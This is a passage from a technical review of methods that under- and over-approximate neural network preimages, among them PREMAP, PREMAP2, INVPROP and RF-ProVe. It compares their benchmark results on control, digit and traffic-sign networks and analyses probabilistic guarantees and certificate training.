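| Lunarlander, widest velocity range | 97 | 90 | 76.2 s | 72.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, vertical position −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 20 | 183 s | 18.7 s |
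| Dubinsrejoin, vertical position −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 43 | 590 s | 41.5 s |

The over-approximation took a fourteenth as long as the under-approximation on the largest Dubinsrejoin region, but almost as long on the largest Lunarlander region. The targets, 0.75 for the under-approximation and 1.25 for the over-approximation, both allow an error of a quarter of the preimage's volume, so they don't favour either direction.

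All these ratios are estimated from random samples, so a difference such as 0.750 against 0.751 is too small to be meaningful. If 5,000 samples fall in the preimage, the standard error of a ratio near 0.75 is about 0.006. The algorithm also stops as soon as the estimate passes the target, which can happen by chance before the true ratio does, so some of the true ratios are probably slightly worse than the target.

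### Why over-approximations usually take less work

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of the box that forms each subregion. Each polytope in an over-approximation has to satisfy these limits as well as the linear upper bounds, and the limits already exclude much of the area that the upper bounds would wrongly include. The polytopes in an under-approximation have to satisfy the same limits, but the lower bounds are stricter, so the algorithm has to split the subregions more finely.

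We can put a number on this. Suppose the preimage fills a share $v$ of the input region. An over-approximation inside the region can't be larger than the region, so

$$\text{coverage ratio} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{v \cdot \mathrm{vol}(C)} = \frac{1}{v}.$$

The region alone therefore meets a target of 1.1 when $v$ is at least 0.91, and a target of 1.25 when $v$ is at least 0.8, with no further computation. By contrast, if the linear bounds are too loose to prove anything, the under-approximation is empty and its ratio is 0, even if the preimage fills 99% of the region.

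The parking results fit this explanation. Each lot covers a quarter of the square, so $1/v$ is about 4 and the square is a very poor over-approximation. The two directions took almost exactly the same time.

For collision avoidance, one polytope was enough to over-approximate the preimage of "Clear of Conflict". When Zhang and colleagues over-approximated the preimage of a different advisory, one of the nine networks needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds, about ten times the median time for under-approximating "Clear of Conflict". The other advisory probably fills a much smaller share of the region, although the paper doesn't report the shares.

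The share can't fully explain the result for Dubinsrejoin. In a separate test on this controller, INVPROP's over-approximation had a final ratio of 1.876, so the preimage fills at most 53% of that region. PREMAP still reduced the ratio to 1.232 with 13 polytopes.

The number of output inequalities may matter here. In Dubinsrejoin, the network picks two actions at once, each from four options, which gives six inequalities. The under-approximation includes a point only if all six lower bounds are nonnegative there, whereas one negative upper bound is enough to exclude a point from the over-approximation. A single lower bound that is negative on an entire subregion therefore makes the polytope there empty, however tight the other five are. An upper bound that excludes no points does much less damage, because the other five can still exclude some.

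### An example where the order reverses

In the small network, one neuron split was enough to under-approximate the preimage of $g \ge 0$ with a ratio of 0.9, but the over-approximation met a target of 1.1 only after the third split.

For the opposite output set, $g \le 0$, the linear bounds swap roles and the order reverses:

| Output set | Share $v$ | $1/v$ | Splits for an under-approximation of 0.9 | Splits for an over-approximation of 1.1 |
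|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g \ge 0$ | 0.3125 | 3.2 | 1 | 3 |
| $g \le 0$ | 0.6875 | 1.45 | 3 | 0 |

Before any split, the lower bound $2x_1 - 1$ has the wrong sign on a region of area 0.25. For $g \ge 0$, the under-approximation misses this region, which makes up 20% of the preimage. For $g \le 0$, the over-approximation wrongly includes the region, but its area equals only 9% of the preimage's area because that preimage is larger.

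More generally, an empty under-approximation misses 100% of the preimage's volume, while an over-approximation consisting of the whole region exceeds that volume by a factor of $1/v - 1$. The two errors are equal at $v = ½$, and the under-approximation starts with the smaller error when the preimage fills less than half of the region. Unsafe outputs are usually rare in a well-trained controller, so over-approximating the inputs that cause them may be much harder than the benchmarks suggest.

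### Handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The input region lets every pixel of a given image vary by up to a fixed amount. They split on neurons and set a target ratio of 0.75 for the under-approximation, with and without the multipliers β that carry a split's condition through the network.

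| Noise per pixel | Polytopes, without β | Polytopes, with β | Ratio, without β | Ratio, with β | Time, without β | Time, with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 0.07 | 247 | 40 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 131 s | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 522 | 290 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 306 s | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 733 | 563 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 507 s | 366 s |

Small steps between rows greatly enlarge the region. Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies its volume by $(7/6)^{784}$, or about $10^{52}$. At 0.09, PREMAP met its target with β but missed it by a wide margin without β.

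That last ratio may be somewhat too high, because the original PREMAP never draws new samples. If it starts with 10,000, the 563 subregions average about 18 each, which is few enough that the bounds could overfit.

In the over-approximation tests, which used rectangular patches, the ratios and the numbers of polytopes were identical with and without β, but the runs with β took 6% to 10% longer.

This is not directly comparable with the jump from 0.165 to 0.751, which came from noise on every pixel. For under-approximations with patches, β raised the ratio only moderately, from 0.382 to 0.427 for a 4×4 patch in the centre and from 0.033 to 0.214 for an 8×7 patch in the corner. So β seems to help under-approximations more than over-approximations, but the type of input region explains part of the difference.

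PREMAP over-approximated the preimage for an 11×11 patch in the centre, whereas its under-approximation fell short of the target with a 4×4 patch. These patch sizes are also weak evidence of a huge advantage for over-approximations, because the over-approximation target of 1.25 is easy to meet when the classifier is right on most of the region. For a 10×10 patch, Zhang and colleagues found that the region already met this target, so they lowered it to 1.1. PREMAP then used 387 polytopes and 262 seconds to reach 1.099. Since the region's ratio was at most 1.25, this removed at most 12% of its volume.

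For the 11×11 patch, PREMAP had to split the region to reach a ratio of 1.25, so the preimage must fill less than 80% of the region. PREMAP used 317 polytopes to reach 1.249. If the preimage filled 79% of the region, for example, the ratio started at 1.27 and the polytopes removed less than 2% of the region.

### Traffic signs

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP, PREMAP2 and ProbSpec on 32×32-pixel colour images of traffic signs. The inputs vary within randomly placed patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, which contain 27 to 108 input values. The fully connected network has three layers of 300 neurons, and the convolutional one has three convolutional layers and a final linear layer. Each run had ten minutes on four processor cores and one graphics card, with a target of 0.9 or 1.1.

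The "hard" cases are those where the first linear bounds didn't already meet the target for every method. The table gives the percentage of hard cases that each method completed in time:

| Method | Under, fully connected | Under, convolutional | Over, fully connected | Over, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 32% | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| PREMAP2 | 79% | 68% | 61% | 50% |
| ProbSpec | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

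PREMAP2 is clearly the best of the three in both directions. ProbSpec splits only input coordinates, which works badly with this many inputs.

The table is consistent with the rule that over-approximations are easier, although it appears to contradict it, because the hard cases are different patches in each direction. ProbSpec completed none of the hard over-approximations, but it completed 85% of all over-approximations for the fully connected network and 89% for the convolutional one, so only about 15% and 11% were hard. By the same calculation, about 74% and 92% of the under-approximations were hard.

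The argument about $1/v$ explains why. If random patches leave the classification correct more than 91% of the time, the over-approximation needs no work, and Björklund and colleagues report that this is common, especially for convolutional networks. The hard over-approximations are the remaining cases, where the patch can change the result more often. ProbSpec's average ratio on the hard cases for the convolutional network was 17.6, so in at least one of them the preimage fills less than 6% of the region.

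The percentages are rough because there are few such cases. For the fully connected network, the published averages and standard deviations are consistent with 14 completed over-approximations out of 23, so the 61% has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Convolutional networks took longer even though they have fewer weights, because they have more neurons. Each of the 28,800 neurons in the first layer takes a 3×3 window of pixels as input, so a 6×6 patch can affect only $8 \times 8 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ of them. The others receive a constant input and don't matter for that patch. But those 2,048 neurons are still more than twice as many as the whole fully connected network has.

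The time also depends on where the patch is. Under-approximations took longer for patches near the centre, where the sign is. Björklund and colleagues used this to find out which parts of an image affect a classifier's output. They combined a traffic sign with three unrelated pictures, one in each quadrant, and placed a 4×4 patch at each position on a grid. The patches that changed the classification for some fillings were all in the sign's quadrant, but in about a fifth of the images no patch changed it. With computing time as a second criterion, their ranking was nearly as good as that of SHAP, an established explanation method. SHAP takes at most a couple of seconds, so it is much faster if one only needs a ranking.

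### Tighter bounds or better splits

An algorithm can improve an approximation by tightening the linear bounds on each subregion or by choosing better subregions. INVPROP concentrates on tighter bounds, which gave it the better over-approximation for parking. On the controllers, Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with a newer version of INVPROP that supports both directions:

| Controller | Direction | INVPROP: polytopes, ratio, time | PREMAP: polytopes, ratio, time |
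|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | under | 81, 0.760, 19.8 s | 25, 0.766, 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | over | 196, 1.119, 225 s | 8, 1.242, 5.8 s |
| Lunarlander | under | 256, 0.756, 325 s | 12, 0.759, 8.1 s |
| Lunarlander | over | 221, 1.378, 358 s | 90, 1.247, 50.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | under | 295, 0.441, 361 s | 20, 0.765, 12.7 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | over | 205, 1.876, 361 s | 13, 1.232, 8.8 s |

Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's lead to its choice of subregions and splits. That is plausible, since PREMAP needed far fewer polytopes in every row even though it doesn't use the output condition to tighten its bounds. But the test changes both the bounds and the splits, so it can't separate their effects. Combining INVPROP's bounds with PREMAP's splits would separate them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this as future work.

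The gap between INVPROP and PREMAP on the Cartpole over-approximation is also smaller than it looks from their computing times, because INVPROP went well past the target of 1.25 and ended with a tighter result than PREMAP. We can't tell from its 225 seconds how long it needed to reach 1.25. The table can't be used to compare the computing times of the two directions either, because PREMAP's Cartpole results match those it obtained on two different input regions, with the larger one used for the over-approximation.

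Comparisons that change only the splitting rule give cleaner evidence. For the controllers, replacing the older rule, which counts samples, with PREMAP's smoothed rule for choosing an input coordinate reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 44% for under-approximations and 51% for over-approximations. The smoothed rule helped most on Lunarlander, where the under-approximation needed 81% fewer polytopes.

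The choice between input and neuron splitting matters even more. These under-approximations all had a target of 0.75, on regions where the varied input has a narrow range:

| Controller | Polytopes, input splitting | Polytopes, neuron splitting | Time, input splitting | Time, neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
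| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splitting always ended with fewer polytopes than neuron splitting, but on Lunarlander it took more than twice as long. With eight inputs, the greedy rule had to build 560 polytopes to make 35 splits, and most of them were discarded. Neuron splitting built only 266 polytopes to make 133 splits.

Björklund and colleagues then compared PREMAP and PREMAP2, both with neuron splitting. They ran each controller ten times on a CPU, with a limit of ten minutes. PREMAP's under-approximations stalled at a ratio of 0.488 for Lunarlander and 0.266 for Cartpole, while PREMAP2 reached 0.75 in 30 and 21 seconds respectively. On Lunarlander, PREMAP processed 4,930 subregions at about 0.12 seconds each, and PREMAP2 processed 172 at about 0.17 seconds each. PREMAP2's advantage therefore comes entirely from needing fewer subregions.

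The results on Dubinsrejoin show the limits of this progress. After ten minutes, the under-approximation ratio was still 0.000 for PREMAP and 0.465 for PREMAP2. The older PREMAP with input splitting had reached 0.751 on the same region in 183 seconds, although on different hardware. For the over-approximation, PREMAP2 with neuron splitting took 2.1 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for PREMAP with neuron splitting and 18.7 seconds for PREMAP with input splitting. So the best way to split a region can depend on whether the preimage is being under-approximated or over-approximated.

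In tests that switched off PREMAP2's changes one at a time, the new scores and the shortcuts mattered more than the tighter ranges in both directions. The tests covered traffic signs, house numbers and general images, with both types of network, and left out cases that finished without a split.

Tighter bounds still make a large difference in some cases, as β did when every pixel of the digit images had noise. The digit network has six hidden layers, compared with two in the controllers, so a condition on a deep neuron can cancel relaxation errors from several earlier layers.

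### Tests by another group and larger networks

The groups that ran most of these comparisons had developed one of the methods being compared. Marta Kwiatkowska co-authored PREMAP and PREMAP2, and Huan Zhang co-authored PREMAP and INVPROP. A method's developers know best how to set it up, which could bias the results in its favor.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, reran the exact method and PREMAP's under-approximations on a desktop computer, as baselines for a sampling method of their own. The results agree closely with the original ones:

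| Task | PREMAP polytopes, original | PREMAP polytopes, rerun | Time, original | Time, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 15 | 15 | 10.8 s | 12.8 s |
| Cartpole, largest region | 66 | 66 | 30.6 s | 32.4 s |
| Lunarlander, largest region | 97 | 97 | 76.2 s | 85.4 s |

The exact method took 6,352 seconds on collision avoidance, almost the same as before.

When Marzari and colleagues raised the target for the largest Dubinsrejoin region from 0.75 to 0.9, PREMAP stopped at 0.787 after 656 seconds with 1,002 polytopes, probably because it reached the limit of 1,000 rounds. It used 325 more polytopes than in the original run but gained less than four percentage points. Even at that rate, PREMAP would need about another thousand polytopes to reach 0.9. Marzari and colleagues didn't test over-approximations, so their rerun can't confirm that these take less computing time.

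All these networks are small by current standards, and Björklund and colleagues leave transformers and larger convolutional networks to future work. In a 2026 paper, Albool and Shoukry trained a network with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs to imitate one block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small transformer language model. They computed certified bounds on the imitating network's preimages. The bounds are guaranteed only for that network, and they checked its connection to TinyBERT by experiment.

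## Approximations that are correct only with high probability

RF-ProVe, the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues, reached 90.1% coverage in 66 seconds on the largest Dubinsrejoin region, where PREMAP did not reach 90%. But about 0.3% of the set RF-ProVe returned lies outside the preimage, and the result does not show which part.

### Uncertain membership instead of uncertain volume

Let $B$ be the returned set. The aim is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, both of these conditions hold:

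$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(B \setminus f_C^{-1}(O))}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{vol}(B \cap f_C^{-1}(O))}{\mathrm{vol}(f_C^{-1}(O))} \ge c.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the algorithm's random samples, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ lies outside the preimage, and $B$ covers at least a fraction $c$ of the preimage. $B$ is neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation, because it can contain points outside the preimage and miss part of the preimage.

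PREMAP also uses sampling, but only to estimate the volume of its under-approximation, whose points are all certain to be in the preimage. For $B$, it is uncertain which points belong to the preimage, and computing the volume exactly would not resolve this.

In the small network, the box $x_1 \ge 0.49$ has area 1.02, and its false region is a strip of area 0.0101 along its left edge. The strip is 0.99% of the box, so the box is acceptable for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A sound method can't return the box, because $g = -0.02$ at (0.49, 0).

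### How many samples a box needs

Call an input positive if the network maps it into the output set. If a fraction $p$ of a box is positive, then $n$ independent uniform samples are all positive with probability $p^n$. Let $R = 1 - \varepsilon$ be the required fraction. A bad box has $p < R$, so it passes with probability less than $R^n$. This is at most $\delta$ if

$$R^n \le \delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

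The inequality changes direction because $\ln R$ is negative. For $R = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the quotient is 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 samples are enough. Marzari and colleagues use $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$ in their main experiments, which require 1,379 samples.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. For small $\varepsilon$, $n$ is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of samples, and so does reducing $\delta$ a hundredfold, from $0.01$ to $0.0001$.

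The test is so strict that the box $x_1 \ge 0.49$, which is just good enough, passes 459 samples only about 1% of the time. A box with a false region of 0.1% passes 63% of the time. Accepted boxes therefore tend to be much better than required if the candidates include some good ones. If 1,000 candidates were all slightly worse than $R$, about ten would pass, all of them bad. So $\delta$ limits the chance that a bad box passes, not the chance that a box that passed is bad.

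### Finding candidate boxes with decision trees

RF-ProVe finds its candidates with randomised decision trees:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the input region and run the network on each to label it positive or negative.
2. Train a decision tree on a random resample of these inputs. The tree repeatedly cuts the region along one input coordinate, choosing cuts that separate positive from negative inputs well, and stops after at most five levels of cuts.
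3. Take each leaf (a box that the tree doesn't cut further) that contains only positive inputs.
4. Draw $n$ fresh inputs from each of these boxes and keep the box only if all of them are positive.
5. Estimate the coverage of all boxes kept so far, and continue with the next tree if it is below the target.

RF-ProVe adapts the random forest, a standard method in which trees vote on each input. RF-ProVe instead collects boxes from all the trees, and these boxes can overlap.

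The filter in step 4 matters because the samples in a leaf can all be positive by luck when there are few of them. When Marzari and colleagues left it out, about 3.5% of the returned set was wrong on Lunarlander and 3.4% on Dubinsrejoin, compared with 0.3% on both when they included it. On Lunarlander, the filter also reduced the number of boxes from 190 to 42 at nearly the same coverage, but increased the run time from 20 to 59 seconds.

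The algorithm skips the fresh draw if a leaf already contains $n$ training samples. With $n = 1{,}379$ and 20,000 samples, this applies to leaves that fill at least about 7% of the region. The derivation above doesn't cover these leaves, because it assumes that the choice of box doesn't depend on the samples, whereas the algorithm selects each of these boxes because its samples are all positive. Drawing fresh samples for every leaf would fix this with little extra computation.

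A theorem also guarantees coverage, but the experiments are far from meeting its conditions. It assumes that the preimage consists of boxes whose sides are at least $k$ times a smallest length $\xi$. The guaranteed coverage for $d$ inputs is then $((k-2)/k)^d$, which is 17% for $k = 10$ and eight inputs. The small network's preimage has slanted edges, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption for any $k$. The theorem also requires more than $n/\xi^d$ training samples. At five levels, $\xi$ is 1/32 of the region's width, so eight inputs would require about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ samples. The coverage figures below are therefore estimates from 10,000 random points, as they are for PREMAP.

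### Testing many boxes

The formula for $n$ limits the error probability for one box. If the algorithm tests 100 boxes that are all slightly too bad, with $\delta = 0.01$ for each, the chance that at least one passes is about $1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$. To keep the total probability at $\delta$ for $m$ boxes, it is enough to allow $\delta/m$ for each:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/m)}{\ln R}.$$

For 100 boxes this gives 917 samples per box instead of 459.

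RF-ProVe doesn't make this correction. Marzari and colleagues write that the number of samples depends on the maximum number of boxes, but the formula in their algorithm, $\ln\delta/\ln R$, doesn't include that maximum. Their total of less than 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes also matches 1,379 per box. With the correction, each box would need 2,761 samples, for a total of 2.8 million.

Their earlier method, ε-ProVe, does correct for the number of boxes. It builds a single tree, starting with the whole input region. If all $n$ samples in a box are positive, it accepts the box. If all are negative, it discards the box, and otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats. The ε in its name is the smallest permitted side length of a box. The method is like ProbSpec with sampled outputs instead of proven bounds. Marzari and colleagues require all $m$ returned boxes to be good at once, which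 has probability at least $(1 - R^n)^m$. For a confidence of 99.9% and $R = 0.995$, they find that 3,250 samples per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and they use 3,500. The correction adds few samples per box because $n$ grows only with the logarithm of $m$.

Another problem for RF-ProVe is that when boxes overlap, their union can have a larger error than any single box. Suppose the preimage is the interval from 0.01 to 1, and the algorithm returns the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0.01 to 1.01. Only 1% of each interval lies outside the preimage, but their union has length 1.01, of which 0.02 lies outside, or almost 2%. The published proof doesn't account for this because it treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union. One could fix this by cutting the boxes into pieces that don't overlap and testing each piece, but that would increase the number of boxes.

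### Comparison with PREMAP and the single tree

The table adds the two sampling methods to Marzari and colleagues' PREMAP reruns from the previous section. All the methods ran on the same computer. The target coverage was 90% for collision avoidance and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. The RF-ProVe results are averages over three random starts.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Measured error | Time |
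|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32.4 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85.4 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
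| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's measured errors are all below the permitted 0.5%, so the gaps in its proof did not visibly lead to excess error in these experiments. Its main advantage over ε-ProVe is that it uses fewer boxes. ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunarlander, but it ran into memory problems on Dubinsrejoin before reaching the target.

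Comparing region counts with PREMAP is less direct. Marzari and colleagues describe all the methods as returning boxes, but PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted sides and don't overlap. Even so, 136 boxes are much easier to inspect than 1,002 polytopes.

Random sampling can estimate the preimage's share of the region without any of these methods. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe took 26.9 seconds to find safe boxes that fill 97.5% of the region, while a million random samples took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 99.25% for the true share. The boxes are useful because they also show where the safe inputs are.

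Sampling can also replace part of the computation of linear bounds. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, estimates the neurons' ranges from samples. In the small network, bound propagation gave an upper limit of 2 for $g$, whose true maximum is 1. Samples would give a limit close to 1 and therefore tighter bounds for later layers. But a sampled range can be too narrow, so the resulting bounds are only probably correct.

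### Small false regions and adversaries

Marzari and colleagues used an exact counter to check ε-ProVe's result for a two-input network. Of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had accepted, two contained false regions, which filled 0.031% and 0.0488% of their boxes, well within the permitted 0.5%. With 3,500 samples per box, the chance of missing these regions is about 34% in the first box and 18% in the second.

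Whether this matters depends on where the inputs come from. If they are spread evenly over the box, an error of 0.03% is rarely a problem. An adversary, however, searches for the false region, and its volume says little about how hard it is to find. Take

$$g = 100 + x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{784},$$

with every input between −1 and 1. The sum of random inputs has a standard deviation of about 16, so $g$ is negative for only about three in ten billion random inputs. A box test with 1,379 samples, or even a million, will almost certainly pass. But the gradient shows that lowering any input lowers $g$, and moving every input from 0 to −0.13 gives $g = -1.9$. A sound under-approximation would exclude this point.

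The search is especially easy here because this function is linear, but *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) has a similar result for nonlinear networks with random weights. A guarantee about volume is therefore weak evidence of safety when an attacker can choose the input. A controller can have a related problem even without an attacker, if the system keeps returning to the same small set of states.

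Better sampling can reduce the risk. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that violations are often too rare for plain random sampling to find. Their method draws samples and keeps those closest to a violation. It then copies them, moves the copies randomly while keeping them within a set distance of a violation, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the samples, the method takes about ten rounds to reach violations that have a probability of $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives an estimate of that probability. If the method finds no violation, this is still only statistical evidence that violations are extremely rare.

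### Enumeration inside training

In October 2026, Clement and colleagues applied RF-ProVe's approach in a setting where a wrong box does no harm. Their safety certificate from the first section is a network $V$ for a control system with state $x$, next state $f(x)$ and safety constraint $h(x) \le 0$. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which the method is based on, $V(x)$ represents the worst constraint violation on the path that starts at $x$. The certificate marks a state as safe when $V(x) \le 0$, and every marked state must satisfy $h(x) \le 0$ and $V(f(x)) \le 0$. The second condition keeps the system inside the marked set forever. Marked states that violate either condition are errors.

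An earlier method by Yang and colleagues searches for errors by following gradients, then retrains $V$ on the errors it finds. When the search finds no more, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming looks for any that remain. Gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points, so it can miss whole regions of errors, in which case the method runs the slow verifier too early.

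Clement and colleagues instead use an ensemble of decision trees to enclose the errors in boxes, and check each state drawn from a box before retraining on it. Some samples are wasted if a box also contains states that are not errors. Errors outside the boxes may remain until the verifier finds them.

The table shows averages over three random starts. The certified share is the percentage of truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe, estimated from simulations.

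| System | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer (model car) | 4 | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

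Enumeration was two to almost five times as fast as gradient search wherever both finished, and the certified region was substantially larger on Robot Arm. The region was slightly smaller on Cart Pole, which Clement and colleagues attribute to curved error regions that boxes fit badly, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The exact speedups are uncertain because the times for gradient search on Robot Arm have a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds. Three runs couldn't vary that much if they had all stopped by the stated limit of 150 minutes, so the limit probably didn't apply to the whole run.

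Clement and colleagues tested whether the boxes help by replacing them with uniform random sampling of the whole state space. On Pendulum, this raised the average number of training iterations from 1,563 to 1,934. On Robot Arm, random sampling produced no proven certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed 2,129.

They then used the RoboRacer certificate as a safety filter, which replaces a steering command with a backup command if the next state would lie outside the certified set. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car crashed every time without the filter and never with it. The proof covers a ReLU network that approximates the car's motion under the backup controller, so the guarantee for the real car depends on how accurate the network is.
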